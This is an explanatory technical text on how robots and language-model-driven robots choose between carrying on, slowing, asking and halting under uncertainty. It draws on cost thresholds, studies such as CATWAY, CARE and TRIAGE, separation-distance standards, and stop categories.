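Halting costs less when there is a hazard because the robot would have to stop anyway. At *p* = 0.05, carrying on costs 5, slowing down 2.45, asking 3.10 and halting 7.70, so the robot slows down.

Each threshold is the point where two neighbouring responses cost the same:

- 100*p* = 1 + 29*p* gives *p* = 1/71, or about 1.4%. Above this, the robot slows down.
- 1 + 29*p* = 3 + 2*p* gives *p* = 2/27, or about 7.4%. Above this, it asks.
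- 3 + 2*p* = 8 − 6*p* gives *p* = 5/8, or 62.5%. Above this, it halts.

If confidence is 1 − *p*, the robot carries on at full speed only when its confidence is above 98.6%. At 97% it would slow down, whereas the robot at the kerb carried on. Since most gaps contain no hazard, a threshold this strict will cause many needless slowdowns. The designers accepted this when they weighted a collision 100 times as heavily as a slowdown.

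Changing the cost of one response moves only the thresholds that border that response. If operators become busier and each question costs 2 more, the expected cost of asking rises to 5 + 2*p*. The robot then starts asking at *p* = 4/27 (about 15%) and halts above 3/8 (37.5%), while the threshold for slowing down stays at 1/71. If the cost of each question rises by more than 3.4 from its original value, the robot never asks. It slows down until *p* reaches 20% and then halts. If instead a collision at full speed costs 200, only the threshold for slowing down moves, from 1/71 to 1/171.

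The example also shows how much the middle levels lower the cost. A robot that could only carry on or halt would switch to halting at *p* = 8/106, or about 7.5%. At a 5% chance of a hazard, it would carry on at a cost of 5, about twice the cost of slowing down. At 20%, it would halt at a cost of 6.8, twice the cost of asking.

### CATWAY's costs and thresholds

Erik Derner's *CATWAY*, published in November 2026, applies three-way decisions to a language model's judgement of whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. An instruction is infeasible if it needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks. It is unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority to give it. Derner chose these losses:

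| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability *π*, or unsafe. The expected loss is 20(1 − *π*) for executing it, *π* + 2(1 − *π*) for asking about it, and 4*π* for refusing it. Executing has a lower expected loss than asking only if 18(1 − *π*) is less than *π*, which requires *π* to be above 18/19, or about 94.7%. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when *π* is below 2/5. The robot therefore asks when *π* is between 40% and 94.7%.

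The thresholds depend on what the robot is unsure about. If an instruction is either clear or infeasible, the robot executes it when its confidence that the instruction is clear is above 2/3, and refuses when that confidence is below 1/4. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot executes it above 5/6 and never refuses, because asking costs less than refusing whether the instruction is clear or ambiguous.

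When all four conditions are possible, the robot executes the instruction only if

*p*(clear) > 5*p*(ambiguous) + 2*p*(infeasible) + 18*p*(unsafe)

Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear, a 6% chance of being ambiguous, and a 2% chance each of being infeasible or unsafe. The right-hand side is 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.70, so the robot executes the instruction. If the chance of ambiguity is instead 2% and the chance of being unsafe is 6%, the right-hand side rises to 1.22 and the robot asks. The robot is 90% confident that the instruction is clear in both cases, so a threshold on that confidence alone could not produce both decisions.

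Asking about an unsafe instruction has a cost of 2 because the person may insist. The question itself accounts for 1, and the other 1 is the expected cost if the robot executes one unsafe instruction in 20 after the person confirms it, at a cost of 20 each. The cost of asking should therefore include the robot's likely mistakes after the answer as well as the operator's time.

### How CATWAY performed

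The language model classifies the instruction ten times, which produces a vote, and rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in one further answer, so each decision takes eleven model generations. Logistic regression combines the vote and the ratings into a probability for each condition. Derner fitted the regression on 432 household instructions and kept it unchanged for every test.

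The tests covered 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory robot arm or an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation instructions by other authors. Derner used three small language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step, making six configurations. The table gives the mean loss per instruction across the six configurations.

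| Method | Generations per decision | Household | New robot domains | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CATWAY* | 11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Two-generation version | 2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Conformal prediction on the vote | 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Model writes a plan with no added check | 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Prompt that asks for an action | 1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

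Derner compared *CATWAY* with the last three methods in each configuration, for 18 comparisons per test set. *CATWAY* had a significantly lower loss in all 18 on household instructions, but in only 9 in the new robot domains and 10 on TRUST-NAV. Its loss was never significantly higher. However, those three methods had no labelled examples. Conformal prediction used the same 432 household instructions as *CATWAY*, and their results did not differ significantly outside the household. The advantage of deriving every decision from costs is therefore clearest under conditions like those of the training data. In the new domains, the prompt that states the costs also came close to *CATWAY* for most models, with one eleventh as many generations.

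The tests included 142 unsafe instructions, and *CATWAY* executed none of them in any configuration. Of the 852 decisions, 849 were immediate refusals and three were questions. A scripted person then confirmed each instruction with words like "go ahead", and the robot still executed none. This result does little to distinguish *CATWAY* from the alternatives, because conformal prediction also executed none and the prompt that states the costs executed only four in its first decisions, too few to show a real difference.

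The low loss came with many false stops. On average, *CATWAY* executed 72% of the clear household instructions at once, whereas the prompt that asks for an action executed 92%. With these costs, 20 needless questions are as bad as one unsafe execution, so the result is consistent with the designer's preferences. People who have to answer the questions may weigh these errors differently. All the decisions were text only, and no robot carried them out, even in simulation.

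### When confidence has too few values

A graded response needs a confidence estimate that takes many different values. If nearly every situation gets the same value, the robot responds to nearly all of them in the same way.

This happened when Derner tested the vote without the ratings. Depending on the configuration, all ten answers agreed on between 74% and 98% of the calibration instructions. To avoid giving zero probability to conditions that received no votes, the method adds a small number *ν* to the count *n* for each condition:

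*p* = (*n* + *ν*) / (10 + 4*ν*)

The value of *ν* comes from the calibration data and is higher when unanimous votes are less reliable. For a unanimous "clear" vote, asking has an expected loss of 1 whatever the value of *ν*. Executing has an expected loss of 28*ν*/(10 + 4*ν*), which is below 1 only if *ν* is below 5/12, or about 0.417.

GPT-6 Luna without reasoning had a *ν* of 0.398, so executing had an expected loss of 0.96 and the robot went ahead. Gemma 4 without reasoning had a *ν* of 0.447, so executing had an expected loss of 1.06 and the robot asked. The robot also asked with Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, which had a *ν* of 0.562. With those last two configurations, the robot never executed a clear instruction in any test, because its decision had become a fixed lookup in which every "clear" vote led to a question.

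For Gemma, asking was reasonable in the household tests, where 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In the new robot domains, all 42 such votes were right, so every question was a false stop. The mean loss there was 0.271, against 0.094 for the prompt that asks Gemma for an action. The next lower value of *ν* that Derner tried would have reduced the loss to 0.039. When he refitted *ν* on 2,000 random resamples of the calibration data, the new value made Gemma ask in 51% of them, so whether its robot would be useful depended largely on chance.

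Adding the three ratings solved the problem, because instructions with the same unanimous vote could now have different probabilities. In the new domains, the robot executed between 89% and 100% of the instructions with unanimous "clear" votes, depending on the configuration. A reasoning step also helped, lowering Gemma's *ν* to 0.112 and Haiku's to 0.063. Derner suggests that operators of a vote-only robot check whether its votes are often unanimous while it also asks many questions that people answer by repeating the instruction unchanged, though he has not tested this warning sign in other systems.

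### Who sets the costs

Liu and colleagues call estimating the costs a main difficulty of the three-way method. Derner chose the losses in *CATWAY* without input from operators of real robots, and describes them as a preference. To check how much they mattered, he varied the cost of an unsafe execution from 5 to 100, and the mean loss in the new domains stayed between 0.05 and 0.09.

Changing the cost of executing an unsafe instruction, *u*, moves only one boundary. The weight on *p*(unsafe) becomes *u* − 2, and the rule for refusing stays the same. An operator who considers accidents worse than Derner did will therefore get a robot that asks more questions but refuses no more often. The change requires no new training, because the probabilities do not depend on the costs.

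Designers who set a threshold by hand are also judging how bad each kind of error is, even if they never write that judgement down. Suppose a robot carries on above 0.9 confidence and otherwise asks a question that always prevents the harm. The threshold is right only if a missed intervention is nine times as bad as a needless question. Putting these judgements in an explicit table lets other people see and challenge them. This matters because the errors affect different people. The company pays for the operator's time, while a pedestrian may suffer the injury, so a company that counts only its own expenses would choose thresholds that are too lax.

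The cost of refusing is also uncertain. In a 2026 user study cited in *CATWAY*, Horter, Markham and colleagues found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. If a robot refuses so often that people stop using it, a fixed cost per refusal would leave out most of the loss.

### When the confidence is wrong

The expected-cost rule gives the best decision only if the probabilities are right, and underestimating the chance of a hazard can add a very different amount to the expected cost than overestimating it. In the example with four responses, suppose the true chance of a hazard is 10% but the robot estimates 1%. It carries on at an expected cost of 10, when asking would have cost 3.2, so the error adds 6.8. If the true chance is 1% and the robot estimates 10%, it asks at an expected cost of 3.02, when carrying on would have cost 1, so the error adds about 2.

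A designer who expects errors but does not know their direction may therefore want a more cautious threshold. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) gives the example of patients whose predicted risk is 0.04, slightly too low to justify treatment if the prediction is accurate. If the predictions might be too low, doctors may do better to lower the treatment threshold to 0.03. The best adjustment depends on how large the error could be and how much harm it would do in each direction.

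A designer who knows the direction and size of the error can correct for it. Suppose a robot should execute an instruction only if the chance of success is at least 94.7%, but it succeeds that often only when its stated confidence is 0.99. The designer can recalibrate the confidence or move the threshold to 0.99. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that both corrections lead to the same decisions and require the same work, since both require measuring how stated confidence relates to success.

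Neither correction helps if the robot's confidence is right on average but wrong for particular groups of cases. A robot might state 96% confidence for a large set of actions, half by day and half by night, and succeed 99% of the time by day and 93% by night, so that its confidence is perfectly calibrated on average. With a threshold of 94.7%, it would carry on at night when it should ask, and with a threshold of 97%, it would ask needlessly by day.

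Separate thresholds may help if the designer can identify the groups. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a different threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors. A robot could similarly use a stricter threshold after dark.

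### Fixing the error rate instead

Designers who cannot agree on costs can choose a tolerable error rate and let the amount of human help vary. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) studies a version in which the designer limits the error rate among the cases the machine decides alone, and the machine decides as many cases as it can within that limit. Designers can also fix the amount of help, which suits a company whose operators have limited time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that, for a choice between two answers, the best rule with a fixed share of undecided cases is the same as the best rule with some fixed cost per undecided case, so fixing the share sets a cost indirectly. The paper's algorithm finds that cost by trying a value, checking the resulting share and narrowing the range.

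*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the error rate with a system called CARE, which handles yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a robot should start on an instruction immediately. The model gives an answer with a confidence score, and CARE corrects both using people's past answers to similar cases. For example, a mistake at one road junction can change CARE's judgement of similar junctions.

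To set the threshold, CARE builds several versions of the corrected model, each leaving out some of the past cases, and checks how confident each version is when it gets the left-out cases wrong. Confident mistakes and disagreement between the versions both raise the threshold. If confidence on a new case falls below the threshold, a person decides the case, and CARE uses their answer to improve later corrections.

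The researchers tested CARE on 10,000 driving scenarios from the nuPlan dataset, where the task was to predict whether a vehicle would come within a second of a collision:

| Target error rate | Actual error rate | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 74.6% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 37.7% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 26.6% |
| 7.5% | 6.1% | 18.1% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 12.4% |

The table shows that as the error target gets stricter, avoiding each further error takes more questions. Moving from the 10% target to the 5% target takes about 4.5 extra questions for each error avoided, while moving from 3% to 1% takes about 16. A designer who chooses the 1% target has in effect judged an error to be at least 16 times as bad as a question.

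Learning from the answers reduced the need for help. At the 5% target, CARE sent 43.8% of the first 1,000 scenarios to a person and 25.6% of the last 1,000. It also asked for help more often in dangerous scenes. By the end, it asked about roughly half of the scenarios where a simple prediction showed a collision less than a second away, but only 10% to 12% of those where it showed no collision. In a separate test on whether to dispatch a robot, CARE sent 50.8% of cases to a person at the 5% target, compared with 90.5% for a method that calibrated the model's confidence but did not correct its answers.

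The target can make the robot look more reliable than it is, because it counts all cases, including those that a person decided. In the dispatch test, 4.8% of all final decisions were wrong, but CARE made only 49.2% of the decisions alone, so almost one in ten of its own decisions was wrong. A designer who wants the robot to be right 95% of the time when it acts alone would have to limit the error rate of those decisions directly.

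CARE's standard target also counts dispatching a robot on an unsuitable task the same as holding it back from a suitable one, so a 5% error rate could consist mostly of missed interventions or mostly of false stops. *CATWAY*'s table assigns a separate loss to each type of error, but it offers no guarantee about how often either will occur. A designer could combine the approaches by using the losses to choose responses and setting a separate limit on missed interventions.

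The guarantee in *Careful Judge* holds on average over all cases and assumes that conditions stay the same. In the driving test, the error rate stayed below 5% in each of six scenario types, but the theory does not guarantee this, and the experiments used computational shortcuts that the proof does not fully cover. The guarantee also assumes that the person is always right. Instead of a live person, the driving test used a more accurate simulation and the dispatch test used stored reference answers. In real use, a person's mistaken answer would become the robot's final decision and could also distort CARE's corrections in similar cases.

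## Slowing down and softening movements

In the example with four responses, slowing down greatly reduced the harm from meeting a hazard, because a slower robot senses more before it reaches the hazard, stops in less space and hits less hard if it fails to stop.

Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1.4 metres a second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

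*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *T* its reaction time and *a* its deceleration. At full speed it covers 0.70 metres while reacting and 0.49 metres while braking, or 1.19 metres in all. At half speed it needs only 0.47 metres. Its camera also takes twice as many pictures of each metre of pavement. *Physical AI* points out that a target can become outdated while the robot is still sensing and computing. A slower robot travels less far on old information, although the people around it move as fast as before.

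Halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) divides contact between a robot and a person into two phases. During the first half second, the robot must limit the peak force of the impact. After that, if the person cannot move away, it must keep the clamping force below the level at which pain begins. Low speed mainly helps with the impact. A slow arm that keeps pushing can still crush a hand against a table, so its designers also need to soften its movements by limiting their force or size.

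Slowing does little for a robot that misreads its sensors. A camera that cannot detect glass at walking pace may also miss it at half that speed, and the robot will still hit the glass, though more gently. Slowing also doesn't help when the robot is already in someone's way. If a robot takes four seconds to clear a kerb ramp at full speed, a wheelchair user has to wait eight seconds at half speed.

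### Speed and separation near people

Factory robots already adjust their speed to the distance of nearby people. Under this method, called speed and separation monitoring, a robot must keep far enough from a person to stop before the two touch. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace its move into ISO 10218-2:2025, the safety standard for industrial robot installations. Section 5.14.5 now covers the method, and the distance formula is in Annex L, which is binding on anyone who claims to meet the standard. Part 1 of the standard excludes medical robots and service robots that interact with the public, so a delivery robot falls outside its scope, but it still needs enough distance to stop before touching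 someone on the pavement.

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula for the protective separation distance:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

The first three terms are the distances that the person and the robot cover before the robot stops. *C* allows for a body part that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. *Z*_d and *Z*_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

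Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second, the speed that the rule assumes when the system does not measure the person's speed. The robot approaches at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.4 seconds. At half speed it brakes in 0.2 seconds. Distances are in metres:

| | Robot at 1 m/s, uncertainty 0.1 m | Robot at 1 m/s, uncertainty 0.4 m | Robot at 0.5 m/s, uncertainty 0.4 m |
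|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach while the robot reacts and brakes (*S*ₕ) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Robot's movement while reacting (*S*ᵣ) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Robot's movement while braking (*S*ₛ) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Intrusion allowance (*C*) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Position uncertainty (*Z*_d + *Z*_r) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Required distance (*S*ₚ) | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.08 |

The braking distance is calculated from the robot's average speed as it slows to a stop, as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) does for a real arm. Uncertainty about position adds to the required distance one for one, so an extra 0.3 metres of uncertainty adds 0.3 metres. Halving the robot's speed shortens the required distance by 0.52 metres, 0.32 metres of it because the person has less time to approach. Almost all the uncertainty is about the person's position, since *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*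 puts a typical error in the robot's own position at 0.1 millimetres.

The same rule can also set a speed limit for a given distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges it as

*v*_max = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT* − *v*ₕ

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *S* is the current distance and *C* now includes the position uncertainty. With the robot above and a person 1.3 metres away, the limit is 1 metre a second when the uncertainty is 0.1 metres and 0.72 when it is 0.4. If the uncertainty reaches 1.04 metres, the limit is zero. The response to doubt is therefore gradual, and the robot stops only when no speed is safe.

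In the specification, *Z*_d comes from the sensor's measurement tolerance. A designer could instead let it grow with the robot's live uncertainty about where the person is, for example by using the margin from conformal prediction. But a margin with 90% coverage would be too small one time in ten. A prudent design would let a learned estimate increase *Z*_d but never reduce it below the sensor's known tolerance.

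Some installations use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. The robot works at full speed when the warning field is empty, slows linearly as a person approaches, and stops when the person enters the protective field. If the fields end at 1 metre and 3 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 2 metres away.

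These rules cause false stops when the system cannot tell what is approaching. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that existing systems treat a driverless transport cart like a person, although a collision with one would cause only financial loss. They propose a smaller distance for machines, and found that thermal cameras could detect a person up to 4 metres away. Similarly, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking*, note that shutting a robot down whenever something partly blocks even one sensor would greatly reduce how much it could work alongside people.

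According to *Time-Optimal Path Tracking with ISO Safety Guarantees*, the rule requires the robot to be motionless when any collision occurs. The rule cannot prevent all contact, because a person can walk into a stationary robot.

### When no path looks safe

A robot that kept 1.3 metres from everyone could hardly cross a busy station. Mobile robots therefore often predict where people will go and plan a path around them, but they can still get stuck. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a complex enough crowd judges every path ahead unsafe. It then stops or makes needless evasive movements, even though a workable path usually exists.

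One reason a robot can fail to find a path between people is that its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose two people stand 3 metres apart, and the possible error in each person's predicted position grows by 0.3 metres for every second the robot looks ahead. If the robot needs five seconds to reach the gap between them, each person could be up to 1.5 metres from the predicted spot. The regions the two people might occupy then meet, leaving no gap in the plan. Slowing down makes this worse, because at half speed the robot needs ten seconds to reach the gap and the regions are twice as wide.

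Better predictions alone would not keep a robot from freezing. Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has little to do with the problem, and *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even when it knows exactly where everyone will walk. If people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, even though they would make room for the robot as they do for one another. In a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, a robot that did not expect this cooperation ran into a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

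Trautman's solution is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the robot expects both to give way a little. He compared several planners over 488 runs in the cafeteria. With nearly one person per square metre, his best cooperative planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. The cooperative approach depends on people noticing the robot and being able to move, so the robot also needs to detect when someone is not giving way.

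Confidence-aware motion prediction, which Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues develop in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, addresses the uncertainty itself. The robot keeps checking how well its model explains a person's movements. It leaves more room when the model fits badly and less when it fits well. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, tested an earlier version on a small drone flying around a walking person. The drone assumes that the person is heading for a known goal and gives each possible step *u* from position *x* the probability

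*P*(*u* | *x*; *β*) = exp(*βQ*(*x*, *u*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*x*, *u*′))

*Q* measures how directly a step leads to the goal, and the sum runs over all possible steps *u*′. The formula matches the one for temperature scaling, with *β* in place of 1/*T*. A high *β* concentrates the prediction on the direct route, while a *β* near zero makes all steps about equally likely. Fisac and colleagues call *β* the model confidence, although it is not a probability and can exceed 1.

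After each step the person takes, the drone updates its belief about *β* with Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the values that predicted the step well. Suppose it considers only *β* = 3 and *β* = 0.1, and starts with each at 50%. The person can walk straight on, with *Q* = 0, or veer left or right, each with *Q* = −1. Veering left has a probability of 4.5% under *β* = 3 and 32% under *β* = 0.1, so if the person does that, the probability of *β* = 3 drops to 12%. If the person walks straight on, the probability of *β* = 3 rises to 72%. The real system uses about ten values of *β* and gradually discounts older steps, so confidence can recover. The planner rejects any point on a path where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%.

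The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill the drone did not know about. The drone that updated its confidence generally stayed further from them than drones with fixed high or low confidence, and reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, the drone that updated its confidence kept about the same distance as the others but finished several seconds faster. When the model was complete, all three drones performed similarly.

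These results show that a robot can reduce needless detours by being cautious only when its predictions are failing, but not that it would avoid freezing in a crowd. The method assumes that people do not react to the robot, the assumption Trautman blames for freezing, and the walkers were recorded, so they could not have reacted. The planner also approximates the risk of a whole path by the risk at its worst moment, which can underestimate the total, though Fisac and colleagues expect frequent replanning to compensate.

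### Choosing the response by the source of the doubt

A robot may be unsure about its sensors or about how its movements affect an object. *TRIAGE*, a method that Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues published in March 2026, uses a separate detector for each kind of uncertainty and softens movements only when the robot is unsure about their effect. The researchers tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to grasp and lift a cube.

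The first detector looks for faulty readings. It compares each new observation *o*, which includes the arm's joint positions and the position of the cube, with observations from normal operation:

*σ*_alea = √((*o* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*o* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the average normal observation, and *Σ* describes how much the readings usually vary and how they vary together. This score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how large a deviation is compared with normal variation. With a single reading, a value three standard deviations from the average scores 3. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores in normal operation.

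The second detector detects changes in how the arm and cube respond. An ensemble of five networks predicts how the observation will change after each action, and the detector measures the gap between their average prediction and what happened. If the networks predict that the cube will rise by 5 millimetres and it rises by 2, the cube may be heavier than usual. The researchers trained the networks on both noisy and clean observations, always with the clean outcome as the target, so that sensor noise alone would rarely trigger this detector.

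The detector's threshold is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the prediction errors in a normal run of 300 steps. The researchers first tried a threshold from separately sampled data, but prediction errors were five to ten times larger when the robot ran continuously, so the detector raised an alarm on more than 98% of normal steps. The threshold from the continuous run reduced this to less than 1%.

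When the first detector passes its threshold, *TRIAGE* replaces the observation with a cleaner one and leaves the action unchanged. When the second does, it multiplies the action by 0.7, so that a command to move 10 millimetres becomes a command to move 7. If both pass, it does both. The researchers compared this with a combined trigger, which makes both changes whenever either detector passes its threshold. The table gives success rates over 1,000 trials:

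| Method | Normal | Sensor noise | Cube twice as heavy | Both disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched policy | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Cleaner observations at every step | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Smaller actions at every step | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Combined trigger | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| *TRIAGE* | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

Under sensor noise, making every action smaller lowered success from 63.8% to 58.4%, because a smaller movement based on a wrong reading is still wrong. With the heavy cube, smaller actions helped, but repairing observations that were already accurate did harm. The combined trigger did worse than the untouched policy under all four changes of weight or friction tested, by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but all four were in the same direction.

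Cutting actions more did not help the combined trigger either. With both disturbances present, its success rate fell from 63.2% with a 15% cut to 54.8% with a 50% cut, while *TRIAGE*'s stayed between 79.1% and 80.4%. A robot with only one warning signal therefore has no good setting, because the two problems need cuts of different strengths.

The size of the advantage may not carry over to a physical robot. The researchers cleaned an observation by adding fresh sensor noise to the simulator's true state five times and averaging the results, but a real robot has no access to its true state. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a physical system could use a filter or a trained noise remover instead, but they did not test one. The harm to accurate observations also came from this procedure, so another method might do more or less harm.

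The detectors could also confuse the two problems outside these tests. An accurate reading from an unfamiliar position can lie far from normal observations, which other methods treat as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. In that case, *TRIAGE* would clean a reading that was already correct. Its thresholds also come from percentiles of normal operation and don't reflect how serious each error would be.

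### Why a learned policy cannot simply run more slowly

Smaller actions lowered success even when nothing was wrong, from 100% to 88.6% in *TRIAGE*'s normal condition. A robot that follows a fixed path can slow down without changing the path, but a policy trained on human demonstrations has also learned their pace. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, October 2026) explains why this learned pace matters.

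Such a policy looks at the scene, predicts a short series of small movements, carries them out and looks again. The obvious way to halve its speed is to split each movement into two half-sized ones. The robot then sees the scene at points between those in its training data. On a straight stretch these views are similar to the training views, but around turns and hesitant movements they can differ enough to make the next prediction worse. Each poor prediction leads to another unfamiliar view. A robot that slows down because its inputs look unfamiliar could therefore make them more unfamiliar.

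*FreeSpeed* adjusts the predicted movements without retraining the policy. It measures the change of direction between each movement and the next as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which gives 0 for a straight line and 1 for a right angle. The largest value in the series, *I*, determines how much to scale the movements:

*f* = *f*_c + (*f*_s − *f*_c) exp(−*λI*)

For a request to run at half speed, *f*_s is 0.5 and *f*_c is a higher value, up to 1. On a straight stretch, *I* is 0 and the movements shrink to half size. As the turns become sharper, *f* rises towards *f*_c at a rate set by the constant *λ*, and the movements stay closer to their original size. In the demonstrations the researchers examined, *I* was highest during grasping and placing, when people tend to hesitate and correct themselves.

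The researchers tested four tasks on a physical humanoid robot, including stacking a cube and pouring almonds. At its original speed, the robot succeeded in 93.8% of trials. The table compares splitting the movements evenly with *FreeSpeed*, and gives the speed that each achieved relative to the original:

| Requested speed | Even splitting: success | Even splitting: actual speed | *FreeSpeed*: success | *FreeSpeed*: actual speed |
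|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 0.57 | 96.2% | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 66.2% | 0.37 | 93.8% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 0.25 | 90.0% | 0.40 |

*FreeSpeed* slowed the robot less than requested, which could explain some of its advantage. But at similar actual speeds (0.40 and 0.37), it succeeded in 90.0% of trials, compared with 66.2% for even splitting. Slowing can also improve success, as in one simulated task where even splitting at half speed raised it from 64% to 82%. In further simulations, success held up when the requested speed changed at random each time the policy made a new prediction. A graded response needs to handle such speed changes because the robot's confidence can change partway through a task.

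The gap between requested and actual speed matters more when the requested speed is a safety limit. If the arm must slow to a fifth of its normal speed because a person is approaching, *FreeSpeed* may let it move faster than that, especially while it is grasping or placing something. A separate controller would have to enforce the limit, and the policy might then fail at its task.

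## Halting, and when a stopped robot is itself a hazard

In the example with four responses, halting had fixed penalties, but its real consequences depend on how the robot stops, what it is holding and where it comes to rest.

### What a stop does to power, motion and a held object

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary* and the same company's *Stop Categories* page describe how they work in its robot arms:

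| Category | Power to the motors | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path |
| 1 | Goes off once the arm is still | The arm slows down along its path |
| 2 | Stays on | The arm slows down along its path and its motors stay powered |

A stop's effect on a held object depends on the gripper. If the gripper loses power along with the arm, a suction cup or an electromagnet may let go, while a spring-loaded gripper keeps hold. A robot carrying a pan of boiling oil could keep its grip and still spill it, because a category 0 stop can jerk the arm off its path. A category 1 stop avoids the jerk, but the gripper may still lose power at the end. A category 2 stop is the gentlest on the object.

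A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so they can start moving again if the controller fails. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for shutdowns when there is danger. Some robots therefore add a monitored standstill, in which the motors stay on while a safety function checks that the joints do not move and typically cuts the power if they do. ISO (2025) lists monitored standstill as a safety function in ISO 10218-1, the part of the industrial robot standard that covers the robot itself.

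A monitored standstill suits halts that come from low confidence. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that category 0 stops can wear out the joint brakes, and that the robot needs a restart after a category 0 or 1 stop. If the motors stay on, a false stop is less disruptive because the robot can resume as soon as a person answers its question. Designers can then reserve the power cut for faults in the robot itself, when they have no reason to trust the motors. Universal Robots uses category 0 this way, for faults in the safety system and for movements beyond a safety limit.

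### Robots that fall without power

A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. A category 0 stop can therefore cause a fall that is more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average weight of current humanoid robots at 66 kilograms and warn that a falling one could trap a toddler or an elderly person.

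According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version of the company's humanoid, Digit, relied on a safety controller outside the robot and fell if it lost communication with that controller. The company moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to rest under control before cutting the power.

Many safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but even in a controlled stop, a walking robot may have to take another step or swing an arm to regain its balance, and could hit someone. Prather and Keller add that its chance of stopping safely depends on its posture and surroundings at that moment. Engineers usually rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour, a measure better suited to parts that wear out, such as relays, than to a robot stopped in mid-stride. No standard test yet measures how reliably a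 robot can keep its balance during a stop. Prather and Keller suggest that robots could monitor their own stability and switch to a safer control mode when it drops.

The risk of falling changes when halting is worthwhile. In the example with four responses, asking costs 3 + 2*p* and halting costs 8 − 6*p*, where *p* is the probability of a hazard. Suppose the robot has legs, and the risk of a fall adds *f* to the cost of halting. The robot should then halt only when

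*p* > (5 + *f*)/8

With no risk of falling, the threshold stays at 62.5%. If *f* is 2, the threshold rises to 87.5%. If *f* is 3 or more, halting is never better than asking, so the robot should stand and balance while it waits for an answer. The calculation assumes that the robot can reach someone who will answer.

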